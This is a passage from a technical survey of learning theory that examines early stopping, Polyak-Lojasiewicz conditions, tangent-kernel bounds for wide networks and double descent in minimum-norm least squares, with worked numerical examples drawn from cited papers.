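The same calculation works for least-squares regression with any number of parameters. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the expected excess risk of gradient descent at every step. Let the labels be ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ², and let λ_j be the eigenvalues of the empirical covariance C. Gradient descent acts on each eigenvector of C separately. Along eigenvector j, it reduces the starting error to a fraction q_j, the product of the factors 1 − η_tλ_j over all steps so far. If b² is the mean squared starting error in each direction, the expected squared error along eigenvector j is

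q_j²b² + (1 − q_j)²σ²/(nλ_j).

With λ_j = 1, b² = θ² and q_j = 1 − u, this is the formula for the mean. The error in direction j is lowest at q_j = σ²/(σ² + nλ_jb²), which is above zero. If the step sizes are at most 1/λ_max and add up to infinity, every q_j with λ_j > 0 eventually drops below its minimising value. Once they all have, further training raises the error in all these directions, so the best stopping time is finite whatever the eigenvalues are.

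Least squares always satisfies PL for some μ, so this is a large class of PL problems in which the population risk rises late in training. The result holds on average over possible values of w*, assuming independent starting errors of equal variance, so an individual problem can behave differently.

The noise term σ²/(nλ_j) is largest for small eigenvalues, and gradient descent fits the corresponding directions last. Late training therefore fits mostly the directions about which the data contain the least information. For a single eigenvalue λ, the best total step length is about log(1 + nλb²/σ²)/λ. If the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite, training may stall before the test error starts to rise, in which case stopping early has no benefit.

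Ridge regression has a similar effect because it adds a penalty (α/2)‖w‖² to the training objective, which keeps the parameters small. In the mean example, the penalised minimiser is z̄/(1 + α), the same model that gradient flow reaches at u = 1/(1 + α). The best penalty, α = σ²/(nθ²), gives the same model as the best stopping time. With several parameters, the two methods differ. Starting from zero, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−λ_j t) of the error along eigenvector j, whereas ridge regression leaves α/(λ_j + α). Sonthalia and colleagues show that the stopped model generally solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each eigenvector.

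The two methods nevertheless predict about equally well in many problems. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient flow at time t with ridge regression at α = 1/t, and shows that the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, on average over signals with no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bounds this ratio by a constant for every linear regression problem in the class it studies, and gives problems in which even the best ridge penalty does far worse than gradient descent. Ridge is slow to remove error in directions with large eigenvalues. If λ_j t = 10, it leaves 9% of the starting error, compared with 0.005% for gradient flow. Ridge can also do better than gradient descent. According to *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional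 gradient descent* (2025), an optimal penalty can be nearly statistically efficient where optimal early stopping cannot. This is compatible with the earlier bounds, which allow gradient descent to have a higher risk than ridge by up to a constant factor.

Combining the two methods gives a case in which the test error itself keeps falling. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that when the ridge penalty α is at least its best value, σ²/(nb²), stopping early never lowers the average risk. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, but curvature alone does not explain the result, because the mean example is strongly convex without a penalty and still overfits. The penalty prevents overfitting by moving the minimiser far enough towards zero that training cannot go past the best amount of fitting.

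Sonthalia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, using the pixels as inputs. They generated the labels themselves, so they knew the true parameters and the noise level. Over 500 steps of gradient descent on MNIST without a penalty, the average risk reached its minimum before the end for all but one of the six step-size schedules, an exponentially decaying one. With half the best penalty, stopping early helped less, and with 1.5 times the best penalty, the risk fell throughout. The CIFAR-10 results showed the same pattern, although the CIFAR-10 model had more parameters than examples (3,072 inputs per image) and the MNIST model had fewer (784).

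### The experiments offered in support

In Lei and Ying's experiment on IJCNN, a standard data set for binary classification, the test error was still falling after 100 passes through the data. Their model applies the logistic function to ⟨w, x⟩ to get a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between that value and the label. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

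They also compared the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical covariance with the number of examples. For small subsets of the data, the ratio was more than a quarter of the number of examples, which violates the theorem's condition. For large subsets, it was as little as a thousandth of the number of examples.

Any overfitting in this experiment would be too small to see in a plot of the test error. IJCNN has 22 input features and tens of thousands of examples. A fully trained least-squares model with 22 parameters and 40,000 examples has an expected excess risk of about 22σ²/80,000, or 0.0003σ², and stopping early could remove at most that much.

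Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the Breast-Cancer, German, Heart and IJCNN data sets, with the logistic function and with the probit function (the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian). For IJCNN they used the split supplied with the data, and for the others they held back 20% for testing. They used the test loss in place of the population risk. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the test loss fell throughout training on all four data sets.

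Heart and German are more informative than IJCNN because they have only 270 and 1,000 examples, although this is still far more than the number of parameters. However, the training may have been too short to reach a turning point. Li and colleagues used step sizes of 10/(t + 1000), a hundredth of Lei and Ying's at every step. The step sizes add up to only 69 after a million steps, and doubling this total takes about a billion steps. In a least-squares problem, the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 would only have halved after the first million steps.

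These models also may not satisfy PL at all. For one example with label 0 and prediction p, the loss is p² and its squared derivative with respect to ⟨w, x⟩ is 4p⁴(1 − p)². The ratio of the squared derivative to the loss tends to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the inequality can hold only on a bounded region of parameters.

Li and colleagues also trained two neural networks without regularisation, and the test loss of both kept falling. The first, trained on MNIST, had a single hidden layer of 128 units and about 102,000 parameters for 60,000 training images. The second was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, trained to detect spam in a collection of 5,574 SMS messages. Li and colleagues do not give its size, but an LSTM with 40 hidden units has 6,400 recurrent weights, more than the number of messages in the collection.

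Neither team added label noise to any of these data sets. The linear models had many more examples than parameters. The MNIST network did not, but its labels were nearly clean. Training on deliberately noisy labels with more parameters than examples would have been a much harder test.

Li and colleagues report that the excess risk on IJCNN, MNIST and the SMS messages falls with the number of examples at about the predicted rate of log n/n². As the previous section explained, the theorem gives this rate for a fixed problem only if the lowest population risk, F(w*), is zero. Li and colleagues plot the test loss without subtracting F(w*), arguing that F(w*) is constant. Since the level the curve approaches is unknown, curves with other rates might fit equally well.

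### When the loss has no finite minimiser

Logistic regression predicts a label y of +1 or −1 and fits its weight vector w by minimising the average loss log(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)) over the training examples. Its predicted probability of y = +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−⟨w, x⟩)). Training data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Making that w longer lowers the loss on every example, so the empirical risk approaches zero but stays positive for every finite w.

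PL also fails on separable data, so the PL theorems do not apply. When the loss on an example is a small number ε, its gradient has length about ε‖x‖. The squared gradient is then of order ε², which is less than με for any fixed μ > 0 once ε is small enough. Separability is common in large models, because any n examples with linearly independent inputs are separable, whatever their labels. On such data, gradient descent makes w grow without limit while its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary.

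Researchers measure the result in three ways. The logistic risk is the expected logistic loss on a new example. The calibration error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The classification error is the share of new examples the model mislabels. Increasing the length of w while keeping its direction fixed changes the logistic risk and the calibration error but not the classification error.

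#### Separable data without noise

Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, assume that the whole population is separable, so the labels contain no noise. Inputs have length at most 1, and some unit vector w* satisfies y⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example. For losses that approach zero exponentially fast, as the logistic loss does, they bound the population risk after T steps of gradient descent. Up to constants and logarithms of n, the bound is

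log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n).

The 1/n term grows slowly with T, quadrupling between n steps and n² steps. This growth can occur in the risk itself, unlike several growing terms that the previous section traced to the method of proof. Schliserman and Koren construct a distribution and a loss of this type whose risk matches the bound. One kind of example has probability 1/n, so it is often missing from the training set. When it is, the trained model misclassifies it, and the loss on it grows as w gets longer. Their loss grows quadratically on misclassified examples. With the logistic loss, which grows only linearly, the same construction gives a risk of at least order log T/(γn).

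Overfitting comes much sooner if the loss approaches zero slowly. For a loss that decays like 1/a² on correctly classified examples, where a = y⟨w, x⟩, the bound is of order (T^(−1/2) + T^(1/2)/n)/γ. With n = 10,000, and ignoring γ and constants, the bound is 0.02 after 10,000 steps and 1 after 100 million.

The classification error need not rise with the logistic risk. Schliserman and Koren point out that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, and that standard results bound that classifier's error. Someone who needs only the predicted labels can therefore train for a long time on separable data without overfitting.

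#### Noisy labels and more parameters than examples

With label noise, overfitting can affect all three measures. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study Gaussian inputs with labels drawn at random from a true logistic model. The model has at least as many parameters as there are examples, so the training data are separable even though the population is not. They prove that for every problem of this kind, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time brings the excess logistic risk to zero as n grows. The calibration error and the excess classification error go to zero with it, since

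excess classification error ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

Without early stopping, the logistic risk goes to infinity. Because of the noise, w misclassifies some share of new examples whatever its direction, and the loss on those examples grows in proportion to the length of w. The calibration error stays above a positive constant, because the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1 while the true ones lie in between.

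The classification error does not depend on the length of w, so it needs a separate argument. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which the number of parameters is proportional to n log n and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. For these problems, with high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess classification error of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴. Early-stopped gradient descent can reach a target error ε with a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε.

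In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters, both the logistic risk and the classification error were low at intermediate stopping times and rose as gradient descent approached an exact fit.

One stopping rule ends training when the empirical risk falls to that of the true parameter vector w*. The model then fits the sample about as well as w* does, and any closer fit would have to come partly from fitting noise. Since w* is unknown in practice, the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but gives no way to find it. As in least squares, stopping early resembles adding a penalty. For every smooth convex objective, the parameter vector after t steps of size η differs in direction by at most 45 degrees from the minimiser with penalty α = 1/(ηt), and is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long.

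*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) gives sharper rates for a different source of noise. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, and each label is flipped with probability p. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 parameters and p = 0.1, the classification error fell and then rose as training approached an exact fit.

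They prove that gradient descent with the right stopping time is minimax-optimal when the eigenvalues of the input covariance decay fast enough, meaning no method can guarantee a faster rate across all problems of this type. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², the excess classification error is of order n^(−2/3). But when d is proportional to n log n, every linear classifier that fits all the labels has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give excess errors of about 0.0001 and 0.07. The stopping rule again requires knowing the true distribution, because it ends training when the length of w reaches four times that of the best classifier.

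The general form of their lower bound for exact fits is of order

(1 − 2p)n/(√n + √d)².

When d is much larger than n, this bound is roughly (1 − 2p)n/d, so it weakens as parameters are added. The factor multiplying 1 − 2p is 1/9 when d = 4n and 1/121 when d = 100n. The bound therefore does not rule out a classifier that has far more parameters than examples, fits every noisy label and still predicts well.

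## Do the conditions hold when a model can fit its training data exactly?

Lei and Ying offer their result as an explanation of why large neural networks predict well even after fitting their training data almost perfectly. The explanation requires the empirical risk to satisfy PL and the condition number L/μ to be at most n/4, or below n/2 in the interpolating case. Wide networks satisfy a local form of PL, which helps explain why gradient descent trains them so quickly. But when a model has enough parameters to fit any set of labels, L/μ is at least n near an exact fit, so the condition on L/μ fails.

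### How the tangent kernel gives a PL inequality

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, derive PL from the first derivatives of the model's outputs. Write h(w; x) for the output at input x and r_i = h(w; x_i) − y_i for the residual on example i, so that the squared loss is ½r_i². Let J be the n by d matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇h(w; x_i). The tangent kernel matrix is K = JJᵀ, which contains the inner products of these gradients. The gradient of the empirical risk is Jᵀr/n, and therefore

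½‖∇F_S(w)‖² = rᵀKr/(2n²) ≥ (λ_min(K)/n) · ‖r‖²/(2n) = (λ_min(K)/n) F_S(w).

So PL holds with μ = λ_min(K)/n on any region where the smallest eigenvalue of K stays at or above the value used. (Liu and colleagues add up the losses instead of averaging them, so their constant has no factor 1/n.)

K has rank at most d, so with fewer parameters than examples it is always singular and this argument cannot establish PL. With more parameters than examples, K is typically singular only on a set of dimension n − 1 in the d-dimensional parameter space, and most points are far from that set. Liu and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If K is singular at some w, there are labels for which the gradient vanishes at w although the loss is positive, so this form of PL cannot hold there for every set of labels.

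For a wide network, the proof extends the inequality from the starting point to the whole training run:

1. At a random starting point w_0, the smallest eigenvalue λ_0 of K is positive with high probability, provided that the inputs are not degenerate.
2. K changes slowly if the second derivatives of the outputs are small. If they are small enough throughout a ball of radius R around w_0, the smallest eigenvalue stays above some λ < λ_0 in the whole ball.
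3. In a network with H hidden layers of width m and a linear output layer, the second derivatives are at most of order R^(3H)/√m, so a wide enough network meets this requirement.
4. If the radius R is at least 2‖r(w_0)‖/λ times the largest norm of J in the ball, the ball contains an exact fit, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast without leaving the ball.

The required width is of order nR^(6H+2)/(λ_0 − λ)². With one hidden layer, R = 10 and λ_0 − λ = 1, this is 100 million times n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Other proofs require smaller widths. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, cite a width of order n^(3/2) as the weakest requirement they know of. Even at that width, a network for the 60,000 training images of MNIST would have billions of parameters.

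### Why L is at least nμ

The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than its smallest diagonal entry. The diagonal entries of K are K_ii = ‖∇h(w; x_i)‖². They also appear in the curvature of the loss on a single example, whose matrix of second derivatives is

∇h(w; x_i)∇h(w; x_i)ᵀ + r_i∇²h(w; x_i).

At an exact fit r_i is zero, and the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is K_ii. The smoothness constant L must be at least this large. Together these facts give

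nμ = λ_min(K) ≤ K_ii ≤ L.

Lei and Ying's theorem requires nμ ≥ 4L, as does Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's high-probability version. The μ from the tangent kernel therefore cannot meet this condition, whatever the data, labels or network width.

If K is non-singular at an exact fit, no proof can establish PL with μ larger than λ_min(K)/n in a neighbourhood of that fit. This is because a small change in w can produce residuals in any direction, including that of the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_min(K). For residuals in that direction, the PL ratio ½‖∇F_S‖²/F_S is almost exactly λ_min(K)/n.

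Making K better conditioned does not help either. In the ideal case K is a multiple of the identity, K = cI. The average loss F_S then has curvature c/n in every direction that affects the fit, and for a linear model a single step of gradient descent reaches an exact fit. But the loss on each example has curvature c, n times as large, so L/μ = n. The speed of full gradient descent depends on the smoothness of the average loss, whereas the generalisation theorem depends on the smoothness of each example's loss, because its proof replaces one example and bounds the effect through that example's gradient.

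Lei and Ying's separate theorem for bounded gradients has no condition on L/μ, but it gives no useful bound in the same setting. Its sampling term is 2G²/(nμ), where G bounds the length of the loss gradient on any example. On example i, the gradient has squared length r_i²K_ii, which is at least r_i²nμ wherever the kernel argument applies. The sampling term is therefore at least 2r_i², four times the loss on example i. This also holds at the starting point, so the bound exceeds the untrained model's loss on every training example.

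### How much noise training can remove

A second calculation uses neither the tangent kernel nor squared loss. Apply PL, in the averaged form that Lei and Ying assume, at the best population model w*:

F(w*) − E F̂_S ≤ E‖∇F_S(w*)‖²/(2μ).

If w* is an unconstrained minimiser, the population gradient vanishes there. The empirical gradient at w* is then an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, and its expected squared length is E‖∇f(w*; z)‖²/n. For a non-negative L-smooth loss this is at most 2L F(w*)/n, so

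F(w*) − E F̂_S ≤ (L/(nμ)) F(w*).

The left side is how much lower the training error is for the best fit to the sample than for the best population model. It measures how much of the unpredictable part of the labels training can fit. Under the condition L ≤ nμ/4, the lowest attainable training error is on average at least three quarters of F(w*). A model that interpolates has zero training error, which is possible only if L ≥ nμ or F(w*) = 0.

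The calculation assumes that w*, the best population model, lies in the region where PL holds. This is always true for linear models, but a network that satisfies PL only near its starting point might have its w* outside that region.

In the one-number model from earlier sections, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so it cannot be improved in general. In least squares with d parameters, n > d examples and label noise of constant variance, a full fit removes exactly a fraction d/n of the noise. L/μ must then be at least d, and the theorem's condition requires at least four examples per parameter, and more for most input distributions.

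### Inputs on a sphere

Suppose the inputs of a linear model are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, which gives each feature variance 1. The loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² has curvature ‖x‖² = d along x, so L = d. The PL constant is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the empirical covariance C. When n and d are large, it is close to (1 − √(d/n))² by the Marchenko–Pastur law, whether d is smaller or larger than n.

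| | n = 5,000, d = 50 | n = 500, d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 50 | 5,000 |
| μ | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| L/μ | 62 | 1,070 |
| Largest L/μ allowed, n/4 | 1,250 | 125 |
| Largest eigenvalue of C divided by μ | 1.5 | 3.7 |

With 100 examples per parameter, the condition holds easily. With ten parameters per example, L/μ is more than eight times the limit. The condition number for full gradient descent, shown in the last row, is small in both cases. The overparameterised model is easy to train to an exact fit, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the result.

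In this family of problems, L/μ ≤ n/4 holds exactly when √(d/n) ≤ 1/3, which means there are at least nine examples per parameter. When d > n, L/μ equals n/(1 − √(n/d))², which falls towards n as parameters are added but never goes below it.

Li and colleagues' theorem excludes overparameterised models more directly, since it requires n to exceed a constant times (L/μ)²d. The neural network in their MNIST experiment has more parameters than training images, so it fails this condition if the constant is at least 1. In the sphere example with d = 50, μ is 1 for the population risk, and the theorem requires about 125,000 examples, ignoring constants, while Lei and Ying's condition holds with 5,000.

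### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported that standard image-recognition networks can fit a training set perfectly even after its labels are replaced with random ones. Their experiment is another argument against explaining generalisation by L/μ.

Suppose a fair coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1. No model can predict such labels. Under the loss ½(h − y)², the population risk of any model is ½(1 + E h²), which is lowest when the model always predicts zero. Training from that model overfits in the strict sense: the population risk rises as soon as the predictions differ from zero, while the empirical risk falls to zero. If the network satisfied PL with L < nμ/2, its population risk would be zero by the interpolating corollary. But the risk is at least ½, so the condition must fail.

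K depends on the inputs and the parameters but not on the labels. All vectors of ±1 labels have the same length, so a single ball around the starting point can be large enough for any labelling. Values of L and μ that hold throughout this ball are the same for real and random labels. These values cannot satisfy the condition for random labels, so they cannot satisfy it for real ones either. An explanation of why networks predict well on real data has to involve some property of the labels or of the solutions that training reaches.

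### Local constants

Training on real labels may lead to a different region from training on random ones, so the relevant curvature could differ. Lei and Ying's proof allows for this, because it also works with the local value of μ at w_p^(i), the minimiser for the data set with z_i replaced. This value is

½‖∇F_S(w_p^(i))‖²/(F_S(w_p^(i)) − F̂_S),

which may be much larger than the global constant.

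For a model that interpolates, we can compute this value. The model w_p^(i) fits the n − 1 examples that the two data sets share, so their losses and gradients are zero. Only z_i contributes to the empirical risk, and with f_i for the loss f(w_p^(i); z_i),

F_S(w_p^(i)) = f_i/n and ∇F_S(w_p^(i)) = ∇f_i/n.

Since F̂_S = 0, the local μ is ‖∇f_i‖²/(2nf_i). The proof uses smoothness only to get ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf. The smallest L that satisfies this inequality at w_p^(i) and z_i is ‖∇f_i‖²/(2f_i), which is exactly n times the local μ.

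This is true for every architecture and every smooth non-negative loss. If we insert the local constants, the main inequality in the proof becomes E F(w_p) ≤ E F(w_p), which is trivially true and so gives no useful bound.

The exception is f_i = 0, when the model predicts the left-out example z_i exactly. If L < nμ holds globally, every model that fits the other n − 1 examples exactly must also fit z_i. So if a network fits all but one of its training images exactly, has positive loss on the remaining image, and could fit them all with some other setting of its parameters, then L ≥ nμ for any PL constant μ that covers this network. Ordinary test errors therefore show that the condition fails for interpolating models.

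### Low noise and few dimensions

If the labels contain no noise and the model class includes the true function, F(w*) is zero and the limit on how much noise training can remove has no effect. The whole interpolating corollary then holds for the sphere example with n = 5,000 and d = 50. The training examples determine w* completely, so a model that fits them exactly also predicts exactly. With n = 500 and d = 5,000, clean labels are not enough, because 500 equations cannot determine 5,000 parameters. L and μ do not depend on the labels, so L/μ is still 1,070.

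The number of parameters matters less if the inputs vary in only a few directions. If 500 examples with 5,000 features lie on a sphere of radius √50 within a 50-dimensional subspace, the loss is exactly flat in the other 4,950 directions, and these do not affect μ. L/μ is then about 107, below the limit of 125, so the model satisfies the condition despite having ten times as many parameters as examples. But it cannot fit arbitrary labels exactly, because K has rank 50.

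This way of satisfying the condition is fragile. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the input in each of the other 4,950 directions lowers the smallest non-zero eigenvalue from 0.47 to about 0.0005 and raises L/μ to about 100,000. The noise also makes K non-singular, so the model can fit any labels. Real data often have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so a low effective dimension need not give a small condition number. If the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, but the predictions may still be good.

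The eigenvalue ratio that Lei and Ying measured on IJCNN is not L/μ, although it appears to support their condition for large training sets. The largest eigenvalue of the empirical covariance describes the average loss, whereas L describes single examples. The overparameterised sphere example violates the condition but would easily pass their test, because the corresponding ratio, computed with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, is 3.7.

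The conclusion about IJCNN probably still holds after the correction. The average squared length of an input is the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at most 22 times the largest because IJCNN has 22 features. For the larger subsets, Lei and Ying's ratio was as small as n/1,000, so the corrected value would be at most about n/45, still well below n/4, unless a few inputs are much longer than average. But a linear model with 22 features cannot interpolate tens of thousands of noisy labels, so the measurement is not evidence about overparameterised models.

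### Bounds for wide networks that do not use PL

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, also reject the PL bound for overparameterised networks. They write the bound on the generalisation gap as L/(μn) and call it vacuous because, they report, the condition number of the tangent kernel grows like n/k for typical random inputs with k features. Taken literally, this growth rate gives a bound of order 1/k, which is small for large k but does not shrink as examples are added. Their conclusion is stronger if L uses the same scale as the inputs, because inputs with k features of variance 1 have squared length about k, which makes L proportional to k and L/(μn) at least about 1.

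They replace PL with the fact that a wide network is almost convex near its starting point. Their networks have one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights of ±1/√m. The most negative curvature of the loss is then of order 1/√m. A step therefore stretches the distance between two runs by much less than the factor 1 + ηL in Hardt and colleagues' argument, and if m is at least of order (ηT)⁵, the stretching remains harmless for T steps. The expected gap is then at most a constant times

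(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) · E min_w [F_S(w) + c‖w − w_0‖²/(ηT)],

where c is another constant. The minimum is small if some network near the starting point fits the training data well.

Unlike L/μ, this quantity depends on the labels. Without label noise and with ηT of order n, Richards and Kuzborskij recover a bound on the population risk that Arora and colleagues had derived from the tangent kernel. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is of order yᵀK⁻¹y/n, where y is the vector of labels. If the labels are ±1 and y lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, this expression equals 1/λ, which is small when λ is large. Random labels spread evenly over the eigenvectors, so the expression becomes the average of 1/λ_j, which the smallest eigenvalues can dominate.

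With label noise, Richards and Kuzborskij stop early. They take n^α steps of constant size, with α between 0 and 1. If some network in the class attains the lowest possible population risk F(w*), the expected population risk is at most

(1 + C/n^(1−α)) (F(w*) + C‖w* − w_0‖²/n^α),

where C stands for a constant. If the distance from w_0 to w* does not grow with n, this converges to F(w*), a property that statisticians call consistency. The two error terms balance at α = ½, which gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that means 100 steps and a network with 10 billion hidden units.

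*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022), a later paper from the group that proved the PL theorem, also obtains the 1/√n rate without PL by stopping early. It shows that the parameters move less during training than Richards and Kuzborskij had assumed, which lowers the required width from n^(5/2) to n^(3/2), or from 10 billion hidden units to a million in the example. The paper also covers stochastic gradient descent, which needs about n single-example gradients where full gradient descent needs n^(3/2). If F(w*) is zero, the rate improves to 1/n, but the width must then be of order n³.

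These theorems show that stopping early is safe for such networks, but not that training longer is harmful. The width they require grows with T, so the guarantee no longer applies once T is too large for the network. Liu and colleagues similarly propose a relaxed PL condition that only has to hold while the loss is above some threshold, and they conjecture that many large systems satisfy it until training stops. This condition is enough for fast training down to the threshold, but Lei and Ying's proof needs PL to hold at models that minimise the empirical risk of a neighbouring data set, where the loss may be below the threshold.

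### Measurements in real networks

As Karimi and colleagues acknowledge in their retrospective, PL cannot hold on the whole parameter space of a standard network, because such networks have points with zero gradient that are not global minima. The smallest example is the two-weight network h = abx. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero whatever the label, so the PL inequality fails there unless the label is zero.

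PL can fail even when it is only required to hold near a solution. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In the mildly overparameterised networks it considers, PL fails locally around every differentiable global minimum. The positive results for wide networks therefore do not extend to every network with slightly more units than it needs.

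Other work treats PL as an established property of networks. *Stagewise Training Accelerates Convergence of Testing Error Over SGD* (2018) describes the condition in its abstract as "observed/proved for neural networks". Measurements are more mixed. Islamov and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM on the text collections Wikitext-2 and Penn Treebank, and computed the PL ratio during training. For the inequality to hold at every step, μ would have to be about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁷, PL guarantees that gradient descent reduces the optimisation error a thousandfold only after about 70 million steps, and Lei and Ying's condition requires at least 40 million examples. In a second experiment, on learning a half-space, the gradient almost vanished while the loss was still large, so no useful μ existed.

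Islamov and colleagues found larger ratios near the end of training and accept that PL may hold locally around the solution. *From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) reports a positive ratio for fully connected networks trained on two classes of MNIST digits, and for a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10 with three random seeds. The result depended on the parameters staying close to their starting point. When a network of width 1,024 was trained with step size 0.001, its parameters moved a distance of 1.87 and its PL ratio deteriorated. Halving the step size cut the distance to 0.158, and the lowest PL ratio in that run was higher than the lowest in any other run in the study.

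Both teams used the loss at the end of training in place of the unknown minimum F̂_S. That loss is at least as high as the true minimum, so the estimated optimisation error is too small and the estimated ratio too large, especially late in training. This bias strengthens the negative finding for the LSTM but weakens the evidence for PL near a solution. A run also visits only part of a region, so the lowest ratio along its path is only an upper limit on the region's μ. Any ratio that stays well above zero is useful for fast training, but Lei and Ying's theorem requires a ratio of at least 4L/n.

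## What happens to bias and variance when models grow past exact fit?

In least squares, variance rises as we add parameters until the model can just fit every example, then falls. Geman and colleagues saw a similar fall in their largest networks and attributed it to incomplete training, but in least squares it occurs even when training runs to the end. Whether the larger model also predicts better depends on its bias, which the PL constant does not control.

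### Minimum-norm least squares

Let the d input features be independent with mean zero and variance 1 (isotropic inputs), and let the labels be ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ². Risk in this section means squared error without the factor ½, so the excess risk of w is ‖w − w*‖². When d exceeds n, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started at zero finds the one with the smallest norm. This happens because every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so w stays in their span, which contains only that exact fit.

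In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derive the risk of this solution. Let X be the n by d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let e be the vector of label noise.

1. *Split the solution.* The shortest exact fit is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Substituting y = Xw* + e gives ŵ = Pw* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e, where P projects onto the span of the training inputs.
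2. *Find the bias.* The solution misses the part of w* outside the span. With Gaussian inputs the span is a random n-dimensional subspace with no preferred direction, so on average it captures a fraction n/d of ‖w*‖². The bias term is (1 − n/d)‖w*‖².
3. *Find the variance.* The noise contributes σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which for large n and d is close to σ²n/(d − n).

For d > n, the excess risk is therefore about

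(1 − n/d)‖w*‖² + σ²n/(d − n).

For d < n, least squares has no bias, and its variance is about σ²d/(n − d).

Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise. If we also average over the inputs, as in the classical decomposition, the mean prediction is n/d times the correct one. The sum of squared bias and variance stays the same, but the squared bias becomes (1 − n/d)²‖w*‖² and the remaining (n/d)(1 − n/d)‖w*‖² counts as variance.

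The variance also equals (σ²/n) Σ 1/λ_j, summed over the non-zero eigenvalues of the empirical covariance C. Near d = n, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is close to zero. The model then has only one exact fit, or little choice among exact fits, and may need huge parameters to reproduce the noise. With more features, it can spread the same fit over many small parameters, so the variance falls.

For least squares, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of C is the PL constant μ. When d is at least n, the variance is therefore at most σ²/μ, so a large μ guarantees both small variance and fast training. The bias depends only on which directions the training inputs span, so μ does not affect it.

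In the overparameterised example from the previous section, with n = 500 and d = 5,000, gradient descent cuts the training error a thousandfold within about 26 steps. The variance is only 0.11σ², the same as for a model with 50 parameters, but the bias is 0.9‖w*‖², so the model misses nine tenths of the signal. The table gives the risk for other sizes when n = 500, σ² = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 5.

| Parameters d | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
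|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 450 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 500 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 550 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 905 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |
| 50,000 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

Researchers call a curve like this double descent because in most examples the test error also falls before climbing to the peak at d = n. Here the second descent ends at about 905 parameters, and the risk then climbs towards 5, the excess risk of always predicting zero. If ‖w*‖² is no larger than σ², the minimum-norm solution has a higher risk than predicting zero at every d above n.

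The peak depends on fitting without regularisation. With the best ridge penalty, the excess risk at d = 500 is about 1.8. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large n and d, tuned ridge regression beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio d/n when w* has no special alignment with the eigenvectors of the input covariance.

### Adding features to a fixed problem

Each row of the table describes a different problem, because all d features carry signal and a larger d means more to learn. Enlarging a model usually means adding features to a fixed problem. Hastie and colleagues cover this case by giving the model only d of the relevant features. Let φ be the share of ‖w*‖² that belongs to those d features. The remaining share acts as extra label noise.

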